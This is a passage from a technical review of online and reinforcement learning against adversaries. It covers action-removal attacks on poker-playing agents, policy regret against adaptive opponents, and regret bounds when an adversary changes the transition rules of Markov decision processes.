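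Kujur also compared removal with an attack that replaces the victim's chosen move with another. In Kuhn poker, the victim scored −1.01 with removal and −0.24 with replacement, although both adversaries had the same amount of training. The gap more likely reflects how Kujur's replacement adversary worked or how well it learned than a general weakness of replacement. Kujur attributes the gap to replacement leaving the victim able to choose, but that can't be the whole explanation. An attacker that sees each choice and can either replace it or let it stand can imitate any removal by overriding the unwanted move whenever the victim picks it. Liu and Lai's attacker does this.

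### Do the victims fail to recover?

Kujur concludes that victims do not recover, even with much more training. In the five-rank game, a victim that trained for another 15,000 hands under a fixed mask kept scoring between −1.2 and −2.1 with no sign of improvement. But with fewer moves, even a perfect player might score no better. To attribute the loss to a failure to learn, one would have to show that a perfect player could score higher under the same mask.

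Readers can check this by hand in Kuhn poker. Each player puts in one chip and receives one of three cards: jack, queen or king. The first player passes or bets one more chip. A player who faces a bet can match it or fold, and if neither folds, the higher card wins. Kujur lists the moves that the adversary learned to remove when it could mask every state. These removals force the victim to pass with a jack and then match any bet, to bet with a queen, and to pass with a king and then fold to any bet. The victim has no decisions left, so the opponent can work out its best reply to each card.

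| Victim's card | Opponent's card | What happens | Victim's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | opponent bets, victim must match | −2 |
| Jack | King | opponent bets, victim must match | −2 |
| Queen | Jack | victim must bet, opponent folds | 1 |
| Queen | King | victim must bet, opponent matches | −2 |
| King | Jack | opponent bets, victim must fold | −1 |
| King | Queen | opponent bets, victim must fold | −1 |

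The six deals are equally likely, so the victim's average is −7/6, or about −1.17. Without the mask, perfect play would give it −1/18. In the experiments, victims under full masking scored about −1, slightly better than −1.17, perhaps because the opponent didn't always find its best reply. The mask therefore accounts for the whole loss, since the victim had no decisions to make and couldn't have learned anything that would help.

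In Leduc poker, most masks leave the victim two of the three moves, so it could still be choosing badly between them. Kujur's results for table-based Q-learning in the standard game give some clues about whether it does.

| Training and testing | Victim's score |
|---|---|
| No mask | 0.05 |
| Normal training, mask only in testing | −0.58 |
| Continued training under the mask | −2.65 |
| New training from scratch under the final mask | −2.71 |

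A victim that started afresh under the mask and one that had first learned the normal game did equally well, so old habits didn't cause the failure. Both may have reached about the value of the reduced game, or Q-learning may play the reduced game badly from any starting point.

Training under the mask may have made the result so much worse than meeting it for the first time in testing because the opponent trains too. An opponent that has never played against the mask doesn't know that the victim can no longer raise or fold in certain situations. After thousands of hands it does, and it can bet accordingly. Much of the drop from −0.58 to −2.65 could therefore come from the opponent's learning rather than any failure by the victim.

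The victim's algorithm may also matter. Under targeted removal in the five-rank game, DQN scored −2.74, while neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which combines best responses with an average of its past strategies, scored −1.89. DQN tends to settle on one move in each situation, which makes it predictable, as Littman found with Q-learning in grid football. But each agent had its own adversary and its own opponent, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

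A direct test would use an equilibrium solver to compute the minimax value of the game under one fixed mask, then train a new opponent against the victim to see how much more than this value the victim can lose. If the masked version of the largest game were worth about −3, the DQN result would show how valuable the missing moves are, whereas at −1 most of the loss would come from the learner's play. Games of this size can be solved. Kujur mentions that solvers would have to run again on the masked game but reports no such values.

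The study is also limited by having a single author and covering only small games with at most five moves. Scores for Q-learning under targeted removal in standard Leduc range from −2.30 to −3.50 across its experiments, a wider spread than some of the differences interpreted in the study. However, a run of the largest game takes about 17 minutes on a desktop computer, so other researchers could easily repeat the experiments and add the missing comparison.

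### Training for lost capabilities

To prepare the victim for an attack, Kujur removed some of its moves at random during training. Its score under attack improved from −2.45 to −1.82, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Training with a collection of random masks didn't help (−2.64). Random removals rarely affect the decisions that an adversary would target.

MARTA, a method that Mguni, Sun and colleagues published in 2025, trains a team of agents while an adversary decides when to make members malfunction. The team therefore practises handling the breakdowns that hurt it most, not just the most common ones. A disabled member is an extreme case of action removal because it loses all its useful moves at once, but its teammates can take over some of its work, unlike in poker, where nobody else can fold for a player who has lost that move.

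Kujur notes that existing guarantees for methods like MARTA don't directly cover an adversary that removes individual moves depending on the situation, and suggests adapting the methods to handle this kind of masking. Even an adapted method couldn't recover the value of the missing moves. In the masked version of Kuhn poker, a perfectly trained victim would still lose 7/6 of a chip per hand to a perfect opponent.

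## What can a learner guarantee against an opponent that adapts to it?

Even when the rules stay fixed, a learner's past choices can affect how well its next ones turn out, because the opponent has seen them and can respond. External regret doesn't measure this effect because it holds the opponent's moves fixed. A learner that wants a better guarantee must either assume something about how the opponent reacts or settle for what it can secure against any opponent.

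### An opponent that copies

The prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, the copying opponent from the first section, shows how misleading external regret can be. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

A learner that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of T + 4 over T rounds. The opponent cooperates in the first round and defects in the other T − 1. Against those same moves, always cooperating would have earned only 3, so the learner's external regret is zero. But if the learner had cooperated from the start, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 3T.

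Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined policy regret to capture this difference. Let u_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the learner's reward in round t, which can depend on all its actions so far because the opponent may have reacted to them. In terms of rewards, their definition is

Policy regret = max_y Σ_t u_t(y, …, y) − E[Σ_t u_t(x_1, …, x_t)]

where y ranges over the learner's actions and E is the average over the learner's own randomness. External regret has u_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, y) in the first sum instead. It lets the learner change its current action but keeps the history that the opponent reacted to.

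| Learner's play | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | T + 4 | 0 | 2T − 4 |
| Always cooperate | 3T | 2T | 0 |

No learner can keep both kinds of regret low against this opponent. Defecting earns 1 or 2 more than cooperating when the opponent's move is held fixed, so a learner with low external regret must defect in nearly every round and will average about 1. Low policy regret requires an average close to 3, which means cooperating nearly all the time, since alternating between the two moves averages only 2.5. Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that a learner can lower its external regret by making the alternatives look bad, and constant defection does this.

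*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz et al., 2018) proves that the same conflict arises with opponents that remember more than one move, but disappears if both players use stable no-regret algorithms, meaning ones whose choices barely shift when the other player's last few moves change. Multiplicative weights and EXP3 are both stable.

This result is limited because its version of policy regret replaces only the learner's last m actions, for some fixed m. In the Up and Down game from the first section, two players using multiplicative weights settle on Up and Left, and the learner gets 1 per round. If the learner had played Down from the beginning, the opponent would have learned to play Right, and the learner would then have got 2 per round. Switching to Down for only the last few rounds would have gained nothing, since the opponent would still have been playing Left. The learner's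 regret is therefore low by this measure, even though playing Down throughout would have doubled its reward.

### Learning in blocks

Arora, Dekel and Tewari give a simple method for opponents whose reaction depends only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it. The learner divides the game into blocks of τ rounds and plays one action throughout each block. It then gives the block's average reward to an ordinary no-regret algorithm, which picks the action for the next block.

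For the copying opponent, m is 1. With blocks of 100 rounds, a block of defection averages a reward of 1.04 per round if the previous block was cooperation and 1.00 if it was defection. A block of cooperation averages 3.00 after cooperation and 2.97 after defection. In the algorithm's data, cooperation now averages about three times the reward of defection, because all but the first round of each block reflects the opponent's reaction to the current action.

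If the underlying algorithm has external regret R(J) over J decisions, the policy regret over T rounds is at most

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

for rewards between 0 and 1. The first term is the algorithm's own regret, where each decision counts for τ rounds. The second covers the rounds at the start of each block when the opponent is still reacting to the previous block, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. Longer blocks reduce the second term but leave the algorithm with fewer decisions to learn from. When R(J) grows like √J, the best block length grows like T^(1/3) and the policy regret like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, this means blocks of about 100 rounds and a regret of about 10,000, ignoring constants. The algorithm's external regret would be about 1,000.

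The learner doesn't need to know m to use this method, although the method's bound grows in proportion to m + 1. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Dekel, Ding and colleagues that no algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) in general when the learner sees only the rewards of its own actions.

### When the opponent never forgets

Blocks don't help against an opponent with unlimited memory. Suppose the learner's most likely first action has probability p. An opponent that knows which action this is can give the learner a reward of 0 in every later round if the learner starts with it, and 1 in every later round if the learner starts with any other action. The learner's expected policy regret over T rounds is about pT, which is at least about T/k with k actions because p is at least 1/k. Its external regret is zero, because all its actions earn the same reward from the second round on.

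Nguyen-Tang and Arora use the same argument for Markov games, with the learner's first policy in place of its first action. The learner has no information when it chooses this policy and cannot undo the choice, so no algorithm can avoid the loss.

An opponent can also exploit a particular algorithm. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an opponent that repeats EXP3's calculations and sets the loss for each action equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. EXP3 drifts towards choosing all k actions equally often and loses about 1/k per round. If the learner had always chosen the same action, whichever it was, its loss per round would have shrunk towards zero.

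### Adding conditions in Markov games

In a Markov game, the learner chooses a policy for each episode and the opponent responds with its own. Nguyen-Tang and Arora add assumptions about this response one by one until learning becomes possible. In the table, S is the number of states, A the number of actions the learner has per state, H the number of steps per episode, T the number of episodes, and L the number of policies the opponent uses.

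| Assumption about the opponent | Policy regret (ignoring constants and logarithms) |
|---|---|
| None | at least T |
| It remembers only the last m policies | at least √(T(SA/L)^L) |
| It also responds by a rule that never changes | at least min(T, A^(HS)) |
| It also responds similarly to similar policies | at most √T times a factor for the size of the game |

The second row follows their theorem. The paper's summary table has (SA)^H in place of (SA/L)^L, which is larger when L equals H.

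Here m includes the learner's current policy, so an opponent that copies the learner's last move has a memory of 2, compared with 1 under the 2012 definition.

### Response rules that change over time

The lower bound in the second row holds even for an opponent with no memory, which ignores what the learner does. Policy regret and external regret are the same against such an opponent, so the difficulty doesn't come from adaptation. In a game with one state and one step, EXP3 would keep regret low against this opponent. But in a Markov game, the opponent's moves also affect the next state, so each of its policies puts the learner in a different environment, and the learner doesn't know which one it is in.

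*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that works like a combination lock with H binary digits. The learner gets a high reward at the end of an episode only if it has entered every digit correctly. The correct digits never change, but the opponent randomises the states the learner passes through, so those states don't show whether the digits so far are right. The learner can therefore only guess entire combinations, and there are about a billion of them when H is 30.

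A learner can have high regret even when it sees the opponent's moves. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) construct games in which the opponent picks at random from only H policies, yet the learner's regret is at least of order min(T, 2^H)/H. An opponent that never changes its policy can be as hard to learn against if its moves depend on everything that has happened in the episode, because it can then imitate an environment with a hidden state.

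Nguyen-Tang and Arora's bound builds on this work. If S and L are both 20 and A is 2, (SA/L)^L is about a million, so the learner needs at least roughly that many episodes before its regret per episode becomes small. Increasing both S and L by 1 doubles this minimum.

### A fixed rule with one rewarding policy

Suppose the opponent's response rule is stationary, so the same recent policies always get the same response. The learner could treat each of its policies as a single action and try them all. If the opponent's memory is 1, this gives policy regret of order H√(T|Π|), where |Π| is the number of policies. But there are A^(HS) deterministic policies. A small game with 10 states, 5 steps and 2 actions has 2^50, or about 10^15. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 36 years.

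The lower bound shows that the learner can't always avoid this search. The proof uses an opponent whose move gives the learner a reward of 1 in response to one secret policy and nothing in response to any other. Even a policy that differs from the secret one in a single state earns nothing, so failed attempts give no hint of where to look. Learning exactly how the opponent played in an episode doesn't help either, because this doesn't reveal how the opponent would have responded to a different policy.

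This opponent is strange for an adversary because it rewards some policies. A purely hostile opponent would reward none, and the learner's policy regret would be zero. The opponent that never forgets the first action would also cause less policy regret if it punished every choice. High policy regret means that the learner missed a chance to do better, so an opponent can increase it by offering chances that are hard to find. It doesn't measure how much the opponent harmed the learner.

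### Similar responses to similar policies

Nguyen-Tang and Arora call an opponent consistent if its response in a given state and step depends only on what the learner's recent policies do in that state and step. If two sequences of policies agree there, the opponent must respond to both in the same way, even if they differ everywhere else.

This makes learning much easier. If policies are deterministic and the opponent reacts only to the current policy, the learner has A possible actions in each state at each step, so there are at most HSA responses to learn. In the small game above, the learner has to learn 100 probability distributions over the opponent's moves instead of a separate response to each of 10^15 policies. It can then predict the opponent's response to a policy it has never tried by combining responses it has already seen.

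Their algorithm for this case estimates the transition probabilities and these response distributions. It keeps every estimate that fits the data reasonably well, and in each episode it plays the policy that would do best under the most favourable of them. If the policy does as well as predicted, the learner loses nothing. If not, the learner has new data about a part of the game it had misjudged. The policy regret is at most of order

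H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BT)

up to logarithms, where B is the number of the opponent's actions. For large T, this is worse by a factor of about H√(AB) than the best possible rate in a single-agent problem of the same size, partly because the learner also has to learn the opponent's responses.

When the opponent remembers several of the learner's past policies, each switch hurts the learner because the opponent keeps reacting to the old policies for a while. A second algorithm therefore plays each policy for many episodes in a row and collects no data in the first m − 1 of them. As it learns more, it discards policies that look clearly worse than the best. Its regret also grows like √T. This improves on the T^(2/3) of learning in blocks and is possible because the opponent's response rule never changes.

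However, this second bound includes a factor of √(1/d*), where d* is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there. If a policy reaches one state in only one of every 10,000 episodes, the factor is at least 100. The learner must also know an upper limit on m. Both algorithms can learn from a reasonable number of episodes, but they search through all the learner's policies, which may take too much computation to be feasible.

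The copying opponent satisfies every condition. Its memory is short, its rule is fixed, and it is consistent because the game has only one state and one step.

### Would a deliberate attacker be consistent?

Nguyen-Tang and Arora defend consistency as natural for opponents that are self-interested rather than simply malicious. They argue that optimal play against a known strategy must be consistent. This is true in one-step games, but it can fail in longer games, where a good opponent plans ahead.

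Suppose a burglar chooses between two rooms in the first step, and a guard protects the chosen room well or badly in the second. One guard policy protects the left room well and the right room badly, and another does the reverse. A burglar that responds optimally goes right against the first policy and left against the second. This burglar is not consistent, because the guard behaves the same way in the first step under both policies, and a consistent burglar would therefore have to make the same choice against both.

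Nguyen-Tang and Arora also allow approximate consistency, which adds regret proportional to Tζ. If two learner policies agree in a state, the logarithm of the ratio between the opponent's response probabilities under them in that state can be at most ζ. This doesn't help with the burglar, whose probability of going left jumps from 0 to 1, making the ratio infinite.

An attacker could also break the other conditions. The seller who gave items away for 500 days and then charged double followed a schedule, so the response rule changed over time. If an opponent learns by gradient updates, its parameters depend on every earlier episode, so its memory has no fixed limit. The learner can't confirm a memory limit by watching, because an opponent can always wait longer than the learner has been testing it.

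The consistency assumption is easiest to justify for opponents that aren't trying to exploit the learner, such as drivers who respond to what a car does at a particular junction. But it fails even for these drivers if they choose a route based on how the car behaves further on.

Some attackers are easier to deal with even though they are inconsistent. If the game is zero-sum and the opponent plays a best response to the learner's current policy in every episode, no policy can earn more than the minimax value. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that a learner that can see such an opponent's moves can keep its policy regret to order √T with an existing algorithm for finding equilibria.

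Low policy regret also depends on which policies the learner considers. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's main results use deterministic ones. In matching pennies, a learner restricted to deterministic policies loses every round to an opponent that knows its current policy. It still has zero policy regret, because no policy in the set would have done better, although flipping a fair coin would have broken even on average. Their algorithms also work with other finite sets of policies, so a designer could include randomised ones, but the guarantee doesn't require this.

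### Settling for the minimax value

A learner that can't make any assumption about the opponent can still aim for the minimax value. Tian and colleagues measure regret against this value:

Σ_t [v* − V(π_t, μ_t)]

This avoids the problem with external regret because v* doesn't depend on how the opponent would have reacted to a different policy.

If the learner sees the opponent's moves, it can keep this regret to order √T. Tian and colleagues show this for a method that, like minimax-Q, keeps a table with an entry for each pair of moves. Their main result is for a learner that sees only the states and its own rewards. Such a learner can't fill in this kind of table or learn how the transitions depend on the opponent's moves, however long it plays.

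Their algorithm, V-OL, keeps only one value for each state and step. When the learner takes an action, V-OL estimates how good the result was by adding the reward to the current value of the next state. It then uses this estimate to update the action probabilities by a rule like EXP3's. Both the values and the probabilities give extra weight to recent experience, because the opponent may have changed. A parameter G sets how much, and the regret is at most of order

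√(G H⁵SAT) + TH/G + H²S

up to logarithms. With G = 1, which corresponds to the weighting in an earlier algorithm for self-play, the second term grows in proportion to T and the bound is useless. If G grows like T^(1/3), both terms grow like T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. Tian and colleagues don't know whether a faster rate is possible without seeing the opponent's moves.

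This bound doesn't depend on how many moves the opponent has. Five opponents with ten moves each have 100,000 joint moves, and a table covering all of them would be enormous, but V-OL's table stays the same size. The guarantee also holds if all five cooperate against the learner.

In a zero-sum game against a perfect opponent, the minimax value is the most the learner can get. In other games, it may be far less than the learner could have earned. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself at most 1, by defecting. A learner that always defects against the copying opponent gets at least 1 in every round but misses out on the average of 3 it could have earned by cooperating.

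Even in zero-sum games, the minimax value can be too low a target. Liu and colleagues give the example of an opponent in rock, paper, scissors that plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second half. A learner that chooses its moves at random averages 0, which is the minimax value. Always playing paper would win half the games and draw the rest, for an average of 0.5, so a learner with low external regret would have to average at least about 0.5.

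### When the opponent reveals its policy

Liu and colleagues ask what a learner can do if the opponent reveals its full policy after each episode, as might happen if the opponent is a program whose code is public. The learner can then estimate how each of its other policies would have done against the one the opponent used.

The Optimistic Policy EXP3 algorithm treats every policy as a single action. After each episode, it estimates the value of every policy against the opponent's revealed policy, adding a bonus for parts of the game that the learner has seldom visited. In the next episode, it is more likely to choose policies with higher total estimates. Its external regret against the best fixed policy that looks only at the current state and step is at most of order √(H⁴S²AT), up to logarithms. This bound holds for any policies the opponent uses, including ones that depend on the history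 of the episode.

Matching the best policy that also uses this history is harder. Suppose that in each episode the opponent chooses H random bits in advance and plays them one by one, and the learner gets a reward of 1 if its last move matches the opponent's last bit. Every learner averages 1/2 per episode. But if the number of episodes T is far below 2^H, hardly any sequence of opening bits occurs twice, so a policy that had memorised which last bit followed each opening would have been right in nearly every episode. The learner's regret is therefore at least of order min(T, 2^H), even though that policy could not have predicted the next episode. Liu and colleagues show that a learner can still match the best history-dependent policy if the number of different policies the opponent uses grows more slowly than √T.

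Computation remains a problem even when the learner knows the rules. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve low external regret in polynomial time in every such game, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve all problems in NP, which most computer scientists think very unlikely. This holds even if the opponent reveals its policy each time and chooses from a small set that the learner knows in advance. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* reached a similar conclusion earlier.

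That paper, from 2020, shows that a fast algorithm with low regret would also solve learning parity with noise, a problem with no known efficient solution. The game in its proof has only two states and two moves per player, and the opponent fixes its plan in advance.

Revealing the opponent's policy also does little to reduce policy regret, because the learner sees what the opponent did but not what it would have done against a different policy. If the copying opponent announced "defect" after every round, an algorithm that minimises external regret would learn to defect.

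### Games with hidden information

In many games, such as poker, players don't see the full state. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) proves that in such games, if the learner can't see the opponent's observations and actions, its regret against even the minimax value can be exponential in the length of the game. This holds even in a zero-sum game where the opponent always uses the same deterministic policy and the learner knows everything, including that policy, except the probabilities that link states to observations.

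Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, shows that a learner can still achieve low policy regret under stronger assumptions. The opponent must have limited memory and a fixed response rule, as before. Two further conditions deal with the hidden information:

- The learner's own observations over a few steps must be enough to tell different versions of the game's dynamics apart.
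- The opponent's response must change smoothly with the learner's policy. More precisely, a change in the opponent's move probabilities at some point can be at most L times the change in what it would expect the learner to do at that step, given what it has seen.

The learner also starts with a set of possible models of the game and of the opponent's response rule, one of which must be correct. It divides play into epochs and uses a single policy in each. It chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable model that still fits the data. The maximum length of an epoch doubles each time, so the learner switches policies rarely and the opponent has time to settle into its response. A long epoch based on a wrong model would hurt the learner's performance, so the learner runs a statistical test during play and ends the epoch as soon as the data no longer fit the model. Arora proves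 that the algorithm needs this test.

The resulting policy regret is at most of order

H√(Hβ d T) + mH log T

up to logarithms. Here β measures how much statistical uncertainty the learner has to allow for, and d (the Eluder dimension) measures roughly how many policies the learner may have to try before it can predict the results of the others. Arora also proves a lower bound of order √(dT), which holds even if the learner can see everything and the opponent never reacts. The two bounds match in T and d, though the upper bound has additional factors. A version of the algorithm also handles opponents that never fully forget, as long as the influence of old policies fades geometrically.

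The smoothness condition excludes many deliberate attackers, for much the same reason as consistency does. The opponent's response at one step can't depend on what the learner will do at later steps, so the condition still excludes the burglar who chooses a room according to how well the guard protects it. Optimal responses can also change abruptly in games with a single step. In matching pennies, if the learner shows heads with probability 0.501, the opponent's best response is to show tails every time, and at 0.499 it is to show heads every time. The opponent switches completely even if the learner's probability moves only slightly from one side of one half to the other, so no value of L is large enough.

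## What can a learner guarantee when the transition rules themselves change?

The opponents in the previous section changed how they played, but the same moves in the same state always had the same consequences. An adversary that controls the transition rules can change those consequences from one episode to the next, for example by blocking a corridor that a robot used yesterday. A learner can do nearly as well as the best fixed policy when the rewards change arbitrarily, but not when the transitions do, so a guarantee of this kind for changing transitions needs a limit on what the adversary does.

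Most results on this problem assume an adversary that may know the learner's algorithm but chooses all its changes before play begins, so external regret and policy regret are the same.

### When only the rewards change

Let q_π(s,a) be the probability that policy π reaches state s and takes action a there during an episode. If the rewards in episode t are r_t, the policy's expected reward is

V_t(π) = Σ_s,a q_π(s,a) r_t(s,a)

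The probabilities q_π form the policy's occupancy measure. They depend on the policy and the transition rules but not on the rewards, so with fixed transitions each policy has the same occupancy measure in every episode. The learner therefore chooses from a fixed set, and only the rewards change. Methods related to multiplicative weights handle such problems well. The learner can also estimate the transition probabilities from experience, because old observations stay valid.

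*No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 result that a learner can achieve regret of order HS√(AT) however the adversary sets the rewards. H is the number of steps per episode, S the total number of states across all steps, A the number of actions, and T the number of episodes. The learner needs to see only the rewards along its own path.

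If the learner sees all the rewards after each episode, it can guarantee lower regret. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) reduces the main term of the regret bound to √(H³SAT), while the standard lower bound is of order H√(SAT). In a game with 20 steps, 10 states per step and 2 actions, the total reward over a million episodes is at most 20 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2020 bound is about 5.7 million, the new bound 1.8 million and the lower bound 400,000.

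### A hidden sequence of correct actions

The combination lock from the previous section shows why changing transitions are much harder. Take a lock with 20 steps and two actions at each, which gives a reward of 1 at the end for the secret sequence and 0 for any other. At each step the learner sees red or green. One colour marks the good state, where the learner has made no mistakes so far, and the other marks the bad state, where it stays after its first mistake.

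If green always marks the good state, then when red first appears, the learner knows that its last action was wrong and the other one is right. Every failed episode reveals at least one new correct action, so the learner finds the sequence after at most 20 failures.

Suppose the adversary tosses a coin at every step of every episode to decide which colour marks the good state. The learner then sees red half the time whether or not it has made a mistake, so it can't work out the sequence one action at a time. A single error earns the same 0 as 20 errors. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and the learner will try about half of them on average before it finds the right one. A fixed policy that ignores the colours and plays the secret sequence earns 1 in every episode.

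Tian and colleagues use the lock to prove that regret can be at least of order min(√(2^H T), T). The square root comes from a noisier version of the game, in which the secret sequence wins with probability 1/2 + ε and all others win with probability 1/2. To detect this advantage, the learner must try each of the 2^H sequences about 1/ε² times, which takes about 2^H/ε² episodes. The adversary can therefore set ε near √(2^H/T), just too small for the learner to find the sequence in time. The learner loses about ε per episode, or √(2^H T) in total. With 2^20 sequences and 100 million episodes, ε is about 0.1 and the regret is about 10 million.

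*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) extends the bound to any number of actions and states. It shows that the regret is at least of order √(A^H ST), where S is the number of states at each step, and gives a method that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. The exponential growth in regret is therefore unavoidable, but no worse than the lock example suggests.

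### Too little information or too much computation

The lock is statistically hard, meaning that the learner lacks information and a faster computer wouldn't help. This hardness disappears if the learner sees the complete transition rules after each episode, because one episode's rules reveal the whole secret sequence of actions that keeps the learner in the good state. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove more generally that a learner with this information can achieve regret of order √(H³S²AT log A), even if it still sees rewards only along its own path.

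Computation may still be a problem. In 2013, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, studied a learner that sees all the rules and losses after every round of one long game. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each of N policies and rarely switches between them. Its regret is at most

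(4 + 2τ²) √(T log N) + log N

where T is now the number of rounds. The constant τ measures how long the effect of the learner's current state lasts, and the bound requires this effect to fade at a steady rate whatever the adversary does. With 50 states and two actions, there are 2^50 deterministic policies, but the square root of log N is only about 6. The regret is modest, yet the algorithm has to update about 10^15 weights in every round.

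Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm for the general problem would solve learning parity with noise, the problem behind a hardness result in the previous section. Each example in that problem is a string of bits, labeled by whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd, but some labels are wrong. The proof turns each example into a network with two nodes in most layers, where the learner's path ends on one of two edges, one for each possible label. A learner that quickly found good paths would therefore predict the labels well, and some cryptographic schemes depend on nobody being able to do that.

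This proof works only if the adversary controls both the network and the costs of its edges. If the costs come from a fixed distribution, the learner can solve the problem efficiently even when the adversary chooses the networks. The learner can also solve it efficiently if the adversary has only a few networks to choose from, with regret that grows in proportion to the number of networks.

### A limit on total tampering

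Let P_t be the transition rules in episode t. Jin and colleagues measure how far these rules stray from the closest single set of rules P:

C = min_P Σ_t Σ_h max_s,a Σ_s' |P_t(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)|

Here h runs over the steps of an episode, and the maximum covers the states at that step. If an action normally reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and a dead end with probability 0.1, and the adversary changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the innermost sum is 0.2. If the adversary instead sends the learner to a state that the action would never normally reach, the sum is 2, its largest possible value. C is therefore at most 2TH over T episodes. Because of the maximum, altering one state adds as much to C as altering every state at that step by the same amount.

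With a known tampering budget C, the algorithm has regret of order √T + C over T episodes. If C grows no faster than √T, regret per episode still goes to zero at the usual rate. If the adversary tampers with a constant share of episodes, the bound grows in proportion to T and no longer guarantees that regret per episode goes to zero.

The first of the algorithm's two main adjustments is to widen its margins of error. If it has observed an action m times, tampering can have shifted its estimate by up to about C/m, so it adds an amount of this order to the usual statistical margin.

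Second, the algorithm adds bonuses to the estimated value of states. Like EXP3, it divides each observed reward by the probability of observing it. Tampering makes that probability wrong, and the resulting error can be huge for a state that the learner seldom reaches. The algorithm can't detect which episodes were tampered with, so it gives each state a bonus large enough to offset the worst possible tampering. It stops adding bonuses after about C/2H of them for each range of visit probabilities, because an adversary tampering at full strength would have used up its whole budget by then.

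The short form √T + C hides large factors. Without constants and logarithms, the full bound is

HS√(AT) + HS⁴A + C · HS⁴A

where S again counts the states in all steps together. With 5 steps, 20 states and 2 actions, each unit of C adds 1.6 million. The learner can lose at most 5 million over a million episodes, so the bound is informative only if C is below about 2, the cost of redirecting one step once. The algorithm may do much better than this in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

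The guarantee also depends on the benchmark. Jin and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed policy in the altered games the learner played, so changes to the rewards add nothing to the main bound. Earlier work measured it against the best policy in the original game. Under that benchmark, regret must also grow with the amount of reward tampering, because false rewards can hide which policy was best.

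### A limit on drift

A permanent change to the rules adds a lot to Jin and colleagues' measure, C, because it counts again in every later episode. Research on drifting environments instead limits V, the total of the changes between consecutive episodes. A bridge that closes halfway through a million episodes might add 2 to V but a million to C.

A learner can handle drift by using only data from the last W episodes. Its statistical error is about 1/√W per episode, or T/√W over T episodes. Drift within each window makes the data slightly out of date, which adds about WV in total. These two terms balance when W is about (T/V)^(2/3), and the regret is then of order T^(2/3)V^(1/3), ignoring factors that depend on the size of the game. With a million episodes and V = 1, the window is about 10,000 episodes and the regret is of order 10,000. If V is 1,000, the window shrinks to about 100 episodes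 and the regret rises to order 100,000.

Yu and Sra (2019), in *Efficient Policy Learning for Non-Stationary MDPs under Adversarial Manipulation*, also give T^(2/3) as the best possible rate when total drift is bounded, and credit a 2019 paper by Gajane and colleagues with achieving it. They distinguish drift from switching, in which the rules stay fixed between a few sudden changes. A learner facing switches can try to detect each one and then start learning again.

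Yu and Sra also claimed regret of order √T for transitions that change arbitrarily, but the lower bound by Tian and colleagues, who included both Yu and Sra, contradicts this.

Drift results usually measure dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each episode instead of a single policy throughout. This stricter standard makes sense when the rules change permanently. If the bridge closes halfway through, a policy that does well before the closure may be useless afterwards, so a learner could match the best single policy and still do poorly.

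### A limit on which steps the adversary controls

An adversary might completely control one weak point. Schlisselberg and colleagues give the example of a vulnerable router in a communication network. If the adversary can redirect traffic there in every episode, both C and V may grow in proportion to T, even though the rest of the network never changes.

Their model therefore limits where the adversary can act. Transitions may change arbitrarily at Λ fixed steps of the episode, the same ones every time, and follow unknown but constant probabilities at all others. Rewards may change everywhere. If the adversarial steps are consecutive, the regret against the best fixed policy that looks only at the current state and step is at most of order

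H√(TS³A^(Λ+1)) + H³S²A + √(H⁴S²AT)

up to logarithms, with S states at each step. The number of adversarial steps appears only in the exponent of A. With two actions, A^(Λ+1) is 2^4 = 16 for three adversarial steps and 2^21, about 2.1 million, for twenty. Taking the square root, the first term is 362 times as large with twenty steps as with three. To bring that term down to the same amount per episode, the learner needs about 131,000 times as many episodes.

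The other two terms don't depend on the adversary, and they can dominate when Λ is small. Suppose a game has 21 steps, two states and two actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the whole bound falls below the learner's maximum possible loss after roughly 11,000 episodes if three steps are adversarial, and after roughly 17 million if twenty are.

The method works by turning changing transitions into changing rewards, which a learner can handle. For each adversarial step so far, a condition c records the state, the action and the next state. The probability of reaching state s and taking action a in episode t is then

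q_t(s,a) = Σ_c μ(s,a,c) ρ_t(c)

The factor μ depends only on the learner's policy and the stable steps, so it stays the same across episodes. The factor ρ_t(c) is the probability that the adversary's transitions lead to the next states listed in c if the learner takes the listed actions. The learner chooses μ from a fixed set and treats ρ_t(c) times the reward as a changing reward. However, the number of conditions grows exponentially with Λ. A single adversarial step with ten states and two actions already has 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 conditions.

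When adversarial steps are consecutive, Schlisselberg and colleagues remove the exponential dependence on the number of states by treating the block of steps as one decision. The learner picks a plan for the whole block at its start, and the condition includes only the starting state, the plan and the ending state. However, the algorithm is computationally inefficient.

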